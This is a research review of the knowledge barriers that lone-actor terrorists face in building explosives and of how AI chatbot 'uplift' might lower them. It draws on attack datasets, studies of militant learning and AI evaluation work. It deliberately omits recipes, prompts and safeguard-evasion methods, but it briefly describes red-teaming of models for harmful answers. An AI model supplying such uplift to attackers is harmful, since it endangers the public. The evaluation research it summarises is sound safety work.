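# Knowledge barriers to lone actors building explosives, and how AI assistance changes them

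## What stands between intent and an attack

A lone actor prepares and carries out an attack without direction from a group, though often with social ties to people who sympathise with the cause. Lone actors usually have no instructor or experienced colleague to ask, so they are limited by what they can find out and teach themselves. This limit matters more for explosives than for knives or cars, which need little or no special know-how. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now answer questions on almost any subject in plain words, and governments and AI developers want to know how much this weakens that limit.

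Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly survey, lists 45 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks. Nine of them used a blade, and one each used a firearm, a vehicle and an incendiary device. None used a bomb, although bombings made up 11 of the 45 attacks. Europol suggests that simple methods may reflect limited experience, or the lack of a network that could supply resources and guidance. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but they would look much the same if lone attackers preferred knives or could not get hold of anything else, so they can't establish how much of the pattern comes from not knowing how to build a bomb.

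### Who counts as a lone actor

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "lone actor". *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder, reviewed 109 empirical sources from 2010 to 2020 and found disputes about how many people may take part, how much outside support they may receive and what must motivate them.

The sociologist Ramón Spaaij, as quoted in van Buuren's *Patterns of Lone Attackers*, defines lone attackers as people who operate individually, belong to no organised terrorist group or network, and devise and direct their own methods without outside command. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015) reports a broader working definition from a workshop held to settle terms for a European database of cases. It covers "a single perpetrator (or small cell)" who has no direct support in planning, preparing or executing the attack, and whose decision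 to act no outsider directs, though outsiders may inspire it. Some participants objected that peers change how people come to violence, which makes a pair already a group. Others cared more about detection, and so about whether the plotters communicate with the outside world. In their view, a closed circle of three poses much the same problem as one person. The organisers chose the broader definition partly because they could discard a doubtful case later but could not analyse one they had never collected.

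Motives are also hard to classify. Most definitions of terrorism require a political, religious or ideological aim, but lone attackers often mix such aims with private grievances. Some of the workshop's participants wanted to include school shooters, who sometimes act on a hatred of society. Van Buuren asks whether misogyny, as in the 2018 van attack in Toronto, counts as an ideology, and argues that whether a motive is called political depends partly on who is labelling it. Europol describes attackers in 2025 whose beliefs were too mixed or too shallow to label clearly.

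The dispute about outside support matters most for the question of knowledge. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) studied lone-actor extremists in Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, and concluded that most of them were alone only when they carried out the attack, if then. Ties to radical circles, online or in person, contributed to both their motives and their practical skills. In just under a third of cases, other people gave concrete help with preparation, such as advice, materials or a safe house for afterwards. Terry Nichols gave such help to Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and killed 168 people. A related analysis of 55 lone actors, which van Buuren cites, found that 62% had contact with clearly radical, extremist or terrorist individuals and that 31% had at some point been recognised members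 of such groups or participants in them.

Applying the workshop's phrase "without any direct support" literally would exclude many of these people from the category. Schuurman and colleagues would rather retire the term "lone wolf", since it suggests a cunning and lethality that most of these attackers lack. They would instead place cases on a continuum from truly alone to group-based. Kenyon and colleagues describe a version of this idea with three scales: how alone the person was, how much direction they received, and how clear their motive was. Researchers who tried it on 49 British cases found that it captured the variety well.

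One participant in the 2015 workshop argued that a fighter who returns from a foreign war and then plans an attack unaided should count as a lone actor, and under the definition at the start of this section he does. But someone has trained him, so he faces a very different problem from a person who has only read about violence online. A success rate that combines the two is little help in judging what either could learn from a chatbot.

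### The barriers

Between wanting to attack and doing so lie several obstacles, and it helps to keep them apart because AI need not affect them equally.

The first barrier is will, since most people have to overcome strong inner resistance before they hurt or kill anyone. Schuurman and colleagues found that 78% of lone actors had encountered outside encouragement or justification for violence, which suggests that few overcome this resistance entirely on their own.

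The knowledge barrier is the part of an attack's difficulty that comes from not knowing how to carry it out. It includes both facts a person could look up and skill they have to acquire. Materials are a separate barrier, because someone may know what a task requires and still be unable to obtain it. Many states control the sale of explosives and their ingredients for this reason.

Practical execution means carrying out the plan, which takes time, money, a place to work, patience, and composure on the day of the attack. Execution overlaps with knowledge, since skilled people also execute better. But skilled people still abandon projects and make mistakes under stress, and more instruction does not fix that.

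The attacker also has to remain undetected throughout. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* coded 55 lone actors on 198 variables and found that most were neither highly lethal nor, despite their reputation, secretive. They "leak", meaning that they disclose their intent or preparations to others before the attack. Schuurman and colleagues report that 86% communicated their convictions and 58% gave some indication of violent intent, often months or years ahead. Those figures describe, in hindsight, people whom the authorities had already identified. It is much harder to pick out the same signals beforehand among the many people who say alarming things and never act.

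The barriers also interact, because seeking the knowledge to build explosives can lead to detection. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives for an attack on a public figure, and according to Europol they were detected because of their internet searches on the subject.

An attacker has to get past all of these obstacles, so the effect of lowering one is easy to misjudge without knowing how many attackers the others stop. Suppose, for illustration, that one would-be attacker in five gets past the knowledge barrier, one in ten gets past everything else, and the two chances are independent. Then 20 in every 1,000 succeed. If AI doubled the chance of getting past the knowledge barrier, 40 would succeed, an increase of 20. If only one in a hundred got past everything else, the same doubling would raise the number from 2 to 4, an increase of 2.

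The assumption that the two are unrelated is also doubtful. People who cannot work out how to do something difficult may also lack the patience to finish it, in which case better information would change little. Others turn to a simpler method when one is too difficult. The knowledge barrier then affects which weapon they use and perhaps how many people they harm, but does not prevent an attack.

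### Written and practical knowledge

Much of the argument about AI depends on the difference between two forms of knowledge, written and practical. Written knowledge is whatever people can pass on in text. Practical knowledge is skill and judgement that a person gains by doing, or from a teacher who watches and corrects.

Baking bread shows the difference. A recipe gives the flour, water, oven temperature and time. It may also tell the baker to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic, but a beginner has never felt dough like that and doesn't know when to stop. After a dozen loaves the instruction is obvious. Playing the violin in tune is even harder to learn from instructions, and nobody has done it just by studying a chart of where the fingers go.

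The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is more than knowing truths about it. *Gilbert Ryle and the Chinese Skeptic* describes the view he opposed, that a person who acts intelligently first considers the relevant rules and then applies them. On that view, a chef would have to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking, which chefs seldom seem to do. Defenders of the view can answer that the chef does this without noticing, and philosophers still disagree. Michael Polanyi, who named the idea of tacit knowledge, summarized his position as "We can know more than we can tell." For a would-be attacker, it matters less whether someone could in principle turn a skill into rules than whether anyone has done so in a form a beginner can use.

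Some writers call the pair explicit and tacit knowledge, and the political scientist Michael Kenney, in research on how militants learn, calls them techne and metis. The Greek can be confusing because Kenney's techne is the part that goes into a manual, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* treats Aristotle's *technê* as a forerunner of know-how, the practical part.

In some fields, practical knowledge is the larger barrier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the premise that in biology, untrained people more often lack practical skill than written knowledge. The study therefore had people work in a laboratory, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. The balance between practical and written knowledge may be different for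 explosives.

Unlike a book, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions, which is part of what a teacher does. If a baker describes a dense, flat loaf, the chatbot will list likely causes and suggest something to try next time. But the learner still has to notice the right things, describe them correctly, and put in the hours of practice. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the gap between book and teacher a chatbot closes.

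### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other sources they could have used. The baseline is what the same kind of person achieves without AI, usually with ordinary internet access. Researchers often express uplift as the ratio of the result with AI to the baseline.

The choice of baseline can determine how large the uplift appears. Almost any reference work gives large uplift to a person with no other sources, but the same work may give none to someone with a search engine and a free afternoon. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines harmful uplift as the added ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, defines uplift in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) as the margin between what a person could assemble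 from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. Hadley's definition compares information, while that of Vaccaro and colleagues compares what people can do. The two can give different results because a person may receive better information and be no more able to act on it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies improvement, which the evidence does not always show. As Hadley notes, a confident wrong answer gives no uplift. It can also leave a person worse off than if they had never asked.

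A model can therefore answer a harmful request without making a difference to an attacker, and much safety testing checks only whether it answered. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful material out of a model, and Vaccaro and colleagues observe that such exercises stop once the material appears. The testers rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a web search, or whether anyone could have used the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did compare answers with a basic search in a study of fraud, with more than 20,000 evaluations across 14 models. It rated 88.5% of responses low on actionability. Most outputs either refused or were so general that they created no more risk than a basic internet search, and only 5 to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight.

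*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) also distinguishes between whether a system can serve a given harmful purpose at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether people actually use it that way. A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Evidence of actual use is hard to gather because people who misuse a system try to hide it. Even where such evidence exists, it does not show how the system compares with other methods. A chat log on an attacker's laptop proves that he asked, but not how well he would have done using a library instead.

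People who doubt that AI matters here often say that the information was already online, which means the baseline is already high. Hadley replies in CTC Sentinel that they assume a single decisive disclosure, when the effect may build up over a long exchange in which the model gathers scattered material, corrects misunderstandings and offers encouragement. This is a good reason to test people over weeks instead of grading single answers, but it does not establish how large the effect is. Encouragement affects a person's will, so a model could also make an attack more likely without teaching the attacker anything.

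### What is left out, and why

The following sections cover outcomes, rates, study designs and policy. They omit ingredients, quantities, procedures, device parts and technical explanations of why a particular device worked or failed. They also omit assessments of which manuals are accurate, the wording of prompts that drew answers from a model, and methods for removing a model's protections or avoiding detection. Some published sources include such details, but gathering them in one place would help to lower the knowledge barrier, and the questions in this report can be answered without them.

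Researchers work under a similar restriction. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that nobody can ethically test people on the real harmful task, so experimenters substitute safer tasks that require similar abilities, and success at these does not always predict success at the real one. These restrictions also mean that readers have to take some technical judgements on trust, such as an expert's view that a model's answer was correct.

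## What written instructions can and cannot teach

Several researchers who studied how militants learned argued that reading is a poor substitute for training, because a text can pass on facts and steps but not the skill to carry them out. They were responding to a common assumption about the internet. By 2008 militants and their sympathisers had put a great deal of training literature online, and many people thought it had replaced the camps in Afghanistan where al-Qaeda once trained recruits. If the researchers were right, lone actors would be seriously limited. Their argument is good, but the evidence for it is narrower than it first appears.

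### Kenney's fieldwork

For *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, Kenney (2008) interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain and Ceuta, a Spanish enclave on the North African coast. He did this fieldwork in the summer and autumn of 2007, a few years after the Madrid and London bombings, and also used court documents and news reports. He chose people for their knowledge of Islamist militancy and did not seek a representative sample. The British group comprised 21 Islamic activists, 18 government officials, six journalists and researchers, six active or former Islamists and six active or former militants. For Spain, he lists activists, officials, journalists and academics, but no militants. Few working bomb-makers give interviews, so much of what he heard about how attackers learn came from people who had investigated or observed them.

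Kenney distinguishes techne, written knowledge that applies equally well in Waziristan and Madrid, from metis, practical knowledge that varies from place to place. He concludes that militants become competent at building bombs, shooting or surveying targets only by doing these things, and that others have overrated the internet as a source of this competence. In the summary he denies that the internet develops it, but in the introduction he writes only that it is unclear whether it does.

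Metis is also broader than the practical skill of a baker or a violinist. It includes cunning, improvisation and knowing one's way around a place. Some of Kenney's best examples don't involve weapons. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a shorter article he wrote for the National Institute of Justice, describes two of the September 11 hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. Al-Qaeda first meant them to be pilots, but they struggled even to rent an apartment in California, let alone learn English and finish flight training. The men who replaced them had lived in Germany for years. Most lone actors, however, attack the country they live in and already know how to get by there, so the narrower claim about hands-on skill is the one that matters for them.

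The same article contrasts the medical doctors who tried to bomb London and Glasgow in 2007 with the men who bombed London's transport system in 2005. The doctors were much better educated, but they failed. The 2005 bombers, whom Kenney calls petty criminals, killed dozens of people, and two of them had trained in Pakistan. The contrast suggests that general education does not replace training, though the plots may have differed in many other ways.

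Kenney also explains that veterans pass on practical knowledge by telling novices stories, showing them how to do a task and mentoring them, much as tailors, midwives and butchers do. A lone actor may have sympathisers to talk to but seldom has a veteran to teach him. Practising alone takes time, and neighbours or police may notice it, but people who don't practise make mistakes, which also attract attention. An attacker who dies in his attack cannot learn from it. A lone actor usually gets only one attempt, so he cannot improve over a long campaign as the Provisional IRA could.

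### Camps and websites

In *The Internet*, Stenersen (2008) examined what training material jihadist websites carried, who produced it and for what purpose. Stenersen found that al-Qaeda had made few organised efforts to train its followers online. The internet was closer to a "resource bank" maintained and used by largely self-radicalised sympathisers than to the "virtual training camp" people often described at the time.

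*Beyond the Internet* (Kenney 2010) suggests that al-Qaeda made little use of the internet for training because the internet has limited value for that purpose. But if hardly anyone had tried to teach online, the poor results of people who learned there may show only how beginners fare alone with a heap of documents. Those results are much weaker evidence about what a patient teacher could achieve online. Chatbots make that question important, and the research of that period could not answer it.

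The militants' own behaviour is better evidence that reading was not enough for them. Nesser (2008), in *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?*, found that after the invasion of Afghanistan many jihadists in Western Europe still travelled to Pakistan or elsewhere for training, despite the difficulty and risk. People seldom take such trouble for something they can get at home. But they may also have gone for comrades, status or a chance to fight, so the journeys alone don't show how many went for the instruction.

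A 2015 review of Islamist plots against the United States after September 11 also found that the internet was less important than people supposed. It had helped in some respects but had rarely been necessary for radicalisation, communication, organisation or gathering information. However, a tool can be unnecessary and still increase what people manage to do. The review also gives a reason not to expect too much of training. The man who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 had weeks of direct instruction in Pakistan, yet analysts still considered his bomb amateurish.

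*Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism* argues that internet access spread around the world without a corresponding rise in completed attacks by transnational terrorists, and that security services gained at least as much from the technology as terrorist groups did. The second point weakens the first as evidence about whether people learn from online material, because such material could have made plotters more capable while better policing kept the number of completed attacks from rising. The argument also concerns organisations such as al-Qaeda, which had other ways to train people.

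### What convicted extremists did online

*Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, by Gill, Corner and colleagues, covers the behaviour of 223 people who were convicted of terrorist offences in British courts or died carrying out an attack in the UK between 1990 and 2014. The data came almost entirely from press reports and other open sources. Some 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they intended, and the figure was 76% from 2012 onwards. About a third had used online resources to prepare for attacks, but only one in ten had used them to overcome a particular obstacle in planning. That last group included the perpetrators of the 2007 plot against London and Glasgow, who failed despite their online research.

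The odds of having learned online were 2.64 times as high for lone actors as for members of a cell. (The abstract links online learning to cell membership instead, but the results and discussion both link it to acting alone.) Among people who plotted an attack, the odds were 3.34 times as high for those who chose a bomb. Odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. If half of all cell members had learned online, an odds ratio of 2.64 would mean that about 73% of lone actors had.

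Gill and colleagues suggest that a cell pools its members' skills, while a person alone has to look elsewhere. This fits the idea of a knowledge barrier, but it shows only that people tried to overcome it by reading, not that they succeeded. People who carried out lethal attacks were also more likely to have learned online, but this may reflect uneven reporting. The researchers counted a behaviour as absent whenever their sources did not mention it, and journalists probably dig deeper into the lives of people who have killed. Among people who plotted attacks, those who had attended training camps were also more likely to have learned online, so these data can't separate the effects of reading and training.

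In *Same Kind of Different*, a reply to that study, Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017) question whether searching amounts to learning. They point out that a crude search may confuse more than it clarifies, and that too much information can be as unhelpful as none. One person in Gill's data had 17,779 files of ideological material, more than anybody could study properly. Some plotters may have gone online only to check what someone had told them in person. And if one member of a cell downloads material and passes it around, the others appear never to have used the internet, which would exaggerate the difference between cells and lone actors.

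If online learners are poorly prepared, their plots should fail more often. *The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) comes close to testing this. It uses risk assessments to sort 437 convicted extremists in England and Wales, 137 of them classed as attackers, by whether they had radicalised mainly online, mainly offline or through both.

| How the attackers radicalised | Number | Plot reached the execution stage | Plot completed | Share of thwarted plots that police or security services stopped |
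|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly online | 17 | 29% | 18% | 100% |
| Online and offline | 65 | 39% | 22% | 84% |
| Mainly offline | 55 | 66% | 58% | 87% |

The completion rates may be weaker support for Kenney than they appear, because the last column suggests another explanation. Police or security services stopped most of the thwarted plots in every group, and a bomb's failure to detonate accounted for no more than 9% in any group. When police arrest someone at the planning stage, nobody finds out whether he could have built anything. Kenyon suggests in *Thesis overview exploring the role of the Internet in the radicalisation process* that people who radicalised online left traces there that brought them to the authorities' attention. The online group also has only 17 people, so 18% of it is three people. The offline group's plots included more unarmed assaults and criminal damage, which need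 little instruction and are easier to complete.

Professional assessors also rated the online group lowest in capability. Kenyon and colleagues take this as a sign that offline contacts supply knowledge, skills and networks. However, the capability rating combines three factors: personal knowledge and skills; access to networks, money and equipment; and criminal history. When the researchers used all 22 factors in the assessment to predict how people had radicalised, access and criminal history helped to tell the groups apart, but knowledge and skills did not. Contacts and criminal experience may therefore explain more of the gap than know-how does.

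### The limits of known cases

All these studies rely on people who came to public or official notice, which can bias their findings in different directions. Someone who read instructions, got nowhere and gave up will usually appear in no database, so known cases may understate how often ignorance stops people. If researchers count plotters whom police arrested early as failures, they may overstate it, since some of those plotters might have succeeded. Convictions also depend on what the law forbids. Britain prosecutes people for possessing terrorist material, so samples of convicted extremists there include many readers who may never have intended to build anything.

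The argument applies mainly to complex attacks. Gill and colleagues found that people who used simple methods such as arson or unarmed assault were less likely to have learned online, presumably because they had less to learn. In such cases the internet may instead affect people's willingness to attack. Better or worse instructions would have made little difference to Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010. She told police that an online video had convinced her she had a duty to fight.

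### A text and an adviser

Most of this research concerns fixed texts, which are the same for every reader, and even the latest covers people sentenced before capable chatbots were widely available. The writer of a fixed text has to guess what readers already know and cannot tell when one has misunderstood. The reader has to find the right passage, choose between texts that disagree and work out alone why the result does not match the description. Someone learning to sew from a book may find that a sleeve puckers but not know which page covers the problem, or that the skill they lack is called "easing".

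An adviser that answers questions can do much of that work, because the learner only has to describe the puckered sleeve in ordinary words. This addresses Taylor and colleagues' complaint that the internet doesn't necessarily provide targeted answers. An adviser can also help with some of what Kenney counted as metis, such as coping with an unfamiliar language or finding a flat.

Would-be attackers could consult human advisers of this kind before they had chatbots. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* counts 14 American cases, involving 19 people, in which Islamic State members made contact remotely. Some of these members directed plots, and others offered encouragement. People who took direction were not lone actors in the sense used here, but their cases are a closer precedent for chatbots than manuals are. The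 cases are also hard to interpret, because a person could gain both resolve and instructions from the same contact.

A remote adviser still depends on what the learner notices and reports. Assistants that accept photographs and video reduce this problem but don't remove it. A photograph of a seam, for example, doesn't show how hard the sewer pulled the cloth, and the sewer has to choose what to photograph. A beginner also may not realise when the advice is wrong. A teacher in the same room can see a mistake as it happens and guide the learner's hands.

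The learner also still has to practise, and Kenney observed that practice puts an attacker at risk of discovery. Good advice might replace some of that practice by reducing the number of attempts he needs, but interviews from 2007 cannot show by how much.

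## The record of lone attackers

Interviews and prison files give some evidence of how attackers learned, but they don't show how often people who act alone succeed. To find that out, researchers have built databases of lone-actor plots, mostly from news reports and court records. About three-quarters of the recorded plots ended in an attack, but in the main European database only a third of the attacks killed anyone. Plots that relied on explosives led to an attack less often than plots with guns or knives. This is consistent with ignorance holding lone actors back, but also with several other explanations, and the databases omit many of the people whose cases would help to decide between them.

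### The main datasets

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) analysed 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no common profile. According to *The Data Collection Challenge* (Gill, 2020), the team searched news archives, the Global Terrorism Database and lists of convicted terrorists for people who had carried out or planned attacks in Western countries since 1990. Three coders then independently answered more than 180 questions about each person. To get enough cases for statistics, the team included isolated pairs and people whom a terrorist group had trained and equipped but who attacked alone. Such training greatly lowers the knowledge barrier, so an average over all 119 is a poor guide to what untrained people achieve. The team recorded the type of each case, so researchers can analyse the groups separately.

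The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism (CLAT) project covered 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. In *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Analysis Paper*, Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues (2016) report 98 plots involving 124 people and analyse 120 of those people. They used the broad definition from the 2015 workshop and included a case only if they had positive evidence for every criterion. CLAT therefore allows groups of three, which Gill's team does not, but is stricter about outside help.

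*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, by Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), examines fewer people in more detail. The researchers ranked Gill's 119 cases by how much information existed about the preparations, selected 43, and added 12 others, including eight Dutch cases. They obtained police files for five of the Dutch cases and relied on published material for most of the rest. One researcher was responsible for all the coding, and nobody formally tested whether a second researcher would have coded the cases the same way.

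Agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because 43 of these 55 people also appear in the earlier dataset. The systematic review by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder has the same problem, because its 109 sources include several analyses of the same datasets. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, was the most common subject of the 49 sources that examined one or a few cases.

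### From plot to attack

Of CLAT's 98 plots, 72 (73%) became attacks. In the 2018 study, 74% of the 55 people carried out an attack, although some of these attacks failed. Police arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation.

The share of people who set out to attack alone and manage it is probably lower than three in four, because this dataset also leaves out people who gave up unnoticed. If another 100 plots in Europe between 2000 and 2014 went unnoticed, the share that became attacks would be 72 out of 198, or 36%. Nobody knows how many there were, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they missed plots which people abandoned or the authorities disrupted early. The 2018 study is even less suited to estimating a success rate, because its cases were chosen for having plenty of information about preparation, and people who got a long way probably leave more of it.

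Researchers disagree about whether lone actors complete their plots more or less often than groups. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues cite American research in which lone actors had the lower completion rate. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*, cite other work suggesting that lone actors' plots are more likely to reach execution because they are simpler. Both findings could be true, since a plot can reach execution and still fail, and the underlying studies covered different attackers.

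Lone and group attacks are also hard to compare because the attackers themselves may differ. Schuurman and Carthy compared 45 lone actors with 58 group-based terrorists and found that the lone actors had less experience of non-violent activism and had radicalised later. They suggest that poor social skills and isolation may have kept some of them from joining a group. If so, the difference between lone and group attacks reflects both the disadvantage of working alone and the kind of person who ends up alone. Such a person might have learned poorly even with a teacher.

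### How many people they kill

The CLAT plots killed 195 people, an average of 1.99 per plot. Breivik killed 77 of them, and without him the average falls to 1.22. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, falls from 8.30 to 3.23, which is still more than twice the average. Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism: Policy Paper 2*, call attackers like Breivik "effective outliers" and argue that they obscure how ineffective the others are. Only 24 of the 72 attacks killed anyone, so the median number of deaths per attack was zero.

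Breivik's case shows very little about what a typical plotter can do, but estimates of total harm must include it because a few attacks cause most of the deaths. If better information allowed even one or two more people to do what he did, the average number of deaths per plot would rise sharply, even though the median would stay at zero.

The usual comparison with groups, which Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues take from Spaaij's work, is 0.62 deaths per lone-actor incident against about 1.60 per group incident. The CLAT figure for lone actors is much higher, at about 1.66 deaths per launched attack even without Breivik. The two datasets cover different countries and years and have different inclusion rules, so it is safer to compare lone actors with groups within one dataset than to combine rates from both.

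Lone attackers are not always less lethal than groups. According to Schuurman and Carthy, lone actors in the United States have caused more casualties than groups, while elsewhere groups remain deadlier. One likely reason is that Americans can get guns more easily. A person who owns a rifle can kill many people without knowing anything about explosives. The review by Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder also cites a study of Afghanistan from 1997 to 2013 in which lone and group attacks were about equally lethal. These exceptions make it hard to attribute lone actors' generally low lethality to a lack of knowledge.

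### Choice of weapon

Ellis and colleagues break down the European cases by broad class of weapon:

| Weapon | Share of plots | Plots that became attacks | Deaths per attack | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 31% | 100% | 6.65 | 89% |
| Explosives | 17% | 45% | 0.57 | 4% |
| Blades | 12% | 92% | 0.36 | 2% |

Another 21% of plots involved more than one type of weapon. The researchers included these plots when calculating deaths per attack if they could tell which weapon had killed each victim.

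Breivik skews this table too. His bomb in Oslo killed eight people, and Palombi and Gomis report that no other explosive device in the dataset killed a victim. Without him, the rate for explosives falls to zero and the rate for firearms falls from 6.65 to about 4.2, which is still far above the others.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that explosives plots stall because explosives are hard to acquire or produce without detection, and that those that go ahead kill few people partly because an effective explosive is hard to make. The knowledge barrier could contribute to both, but the counts do not separate its effect from that of police work or the difficulty of getting materials. The counts are also small. The explosives-only category contains roughly 20 cases, so two more or fewer successes would move the 45% by about ten percentage points.

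The 100% figure for firearms is also suspect, because it is hard to believe that nobody in 30 countries planned a shooting and then abandoned the plan. A legal gun owner who does so leaves little evidence, whereas possessing a home-made explosive is usually a crime in itself. Failed bomb plots are therefore probably more likely to be recorded than failed shootings, which would exaggerate the gap between the two.

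The availability of weapons also matters. Great Britain had 38 of the 98 plots, but they killed only two people, neither with a gun. France had 11 plots, and four gun attacks there killed 19 people. There is no reason to think the French attackers were better informed.

Of the 120 perpetrators, 21 had downloaded training manuals. Ten of the 21 launched attacks with explosives, and only one of those ten, Breivik, killed anyone. The other 11 were stopped by the authorities or used a different weapon. Having a manual did not guarantee success, but without a matched group who had no manual, we cannot tell whether it helped.

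The 22 perpetrators with military training or experience killed an average of 2.29 people each, compared with 1.47 for the rest. Breivik had no such training, and excluding him lowers the average for the untrained to 0.68. The trained attackers were therefore about one and a half times as lethal as the untrained if he is included, and more than three times as lethal if he is not. Thirteen of the 22 had done national military service, which covers a wide range of experience. Guns caused most of the deaths, so the comparison is better evidence about handling firearms than about building explosives.

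Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues found that 62% of their 55 lone actors chose firearms and 44% tried to construct explosive devices, with some doing both. Their share for explosives is higher than CLAT's, which is 31.6% even with mixed plots included. Their case selection may explain some of the difference, since bomb-making involves a lot of preparation for journalists and courts to describe.

### Why elaborate plans fail more often

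In American data on planned terrorist incidents, more sophisticated plans are more likely to fail. So are plans with more preparatory acts or longer planning periods. These three traits tend to occur together. For example, 56% of the most sophisticated attacks involved six or more preparatory acts, compared with 15% of the least sophisticated.

One explanation is that each preparatory act risks exposing the plot. If, purely for illustration, each act carried an independent 5% chance that someone would notice and stop the plot, a plan with two acts would survive about 90% of the time, one with six about 74%, and one with twenty about 36%. Each additional month also gives family, colleagues and police another chance to notice something.

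Elaborate plans are also harder to carry out, and a plotter may fail at one without anybody noticing. Figures that count both detected plots and botched ones as failures cannot show which is more common. The difference matters a lot for judging AI, because advice that makes a task easier does not in itself keep a neighbour from becoming suspicious. Selection may also produce part of the pattern. If simple plots usually come to light only when the attack happens, while police often discover complicated ones in progress, simple plots will look more successful than they are.

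Lone actors tend to keep their preparations simple. In the American data, 54% of incidents planned by one person involved two or fewer preparatory acts, while 52% of those planned by four or more people involved at least six. But few lone actors act on impulse. Only 11% of the people in the 2018 study decided on violence spontaneously, and Kenyon, Baker-Beall and Binder cite a study of 35 American lone actors in which 63% had planned at length. They also describe an analysis of 264 American incidents in which lone actors went significantly longer than group members between their first preparatory act and their arrest. Lone actors seem to do fewer noticeable things over a longer period, which would help explain how some of them avoid arrest for so long.

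The exact length of preparation is much less certain. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues found that most elements of preparation began months or years before the attack or arrest, but they describe their timeline as suggestive because many dates were missing or vague. When a source gave only a range, they used the earliest likely date, so their averages are probably too long.

### Leakage

All three datasets show that many lone actors tell other people something beforehand, but they differ widely on how many:

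| Dataset | Revealed extreme views | Revealed violent intent | Revealed specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues, 120 people | 46% | about 30% | about 10% |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 119 people | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 55 people | 86% | 58% | 26% |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The 46% covers leakage of any kind, and the other two figures in that row are derived from the researchers' breakdown of it. The 64% counts only cases in which family or friends knew of the intent, while the 58% below it includes people who only gave others the impression that they were doing something suspicious and potentially violent. "Specifics" can range from a named target to some detail of the preparations.

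Differences in the evidence probably explain much of the remaining gap. CLAT relied on news reports and counted leakage only where there was positive evidence of it, so its 46% is probably too low. The 2018 study started from well-documented cases, and people who talk a lot are easier to document, so its 86% may be too high for lone actors in general.

Leakage may also be declining. The review cites American figures of 84% before the September 11, 2001 attacks and 76% afterwards, and a separate study that found leakage was significantly less common among attackers active from 2006 to 2013 than among those active from 1990 to 2005.

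Some of the people who hear these remarks do not sympathise with the attacker. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues used British police files on 49 people who had carried out or planned lone-actor attacks between 1995 and 2015. The files recorded a bystander to the preparations in 63.3% of cases, typically someone who saw worrying behaviour but did not know the plan or share its aims. The timing also seems to favour intervention, because most preparation in the 2018 study started only after leakage had begun. Ellis and colleagues could not check the timing because too many of their cases had no record of when the leakage occurred.

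### Gaps in the evidence

Gill's team coded the 119 cases the same way as the British study of convicted extremists' internet use, counting a behaviour as absent unless a source mentioned it. Gill writes that they found a definite "no" for fewer than 5% of answers, so most of their percentages are minimums. Percentages can also be too high when reporters rely on rumour. Gill gives the example of mental illness, which journalists often imply on very thin evidence.

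Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues report how often they lacked information, and the gaps can be large. They found that 33% of lone actors had practised shooting by themselves, but they had no information for another 33%, so the true share in their sample could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. The sample is also small, at 55 people. Even if it were a random sample of all lone actors, which it is not, the 74% who carried out an attack would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 62% to 84%.

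Police files can fill some of the gaps. In the British study by Gill, Corner and colleagues, investigators found evidence of bomb-making manuals at the homes or on the property of 71.4% of the 49 people. Most (81.6%) had learned from online sources, while only about 16% had received hands-on training. In CLAT, which relied on published sources, 21 of 120 people (17.5%) had downloaded a training manual. Part of this difference may be real, since Britain prosecutes people for possessing such material and CLAT covers many other countries, but it is large enough to suggest that the press misses a great deal. The British figures also suggest that most of these people had written instructions but lacked a teacher.

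CLAT may be missing whole categories of cases. It has no plots for ten of its 30 countries, including Hungary, where xenophobic violence is known to have occurred but detailed news coverage was hard to find. Chance also helped uncover 40% of the right-wing extremists in the database who weren't identified during or just after an incident, for example when police were investigating an unrelated offence. Other plotters were therefore probably never discovered.

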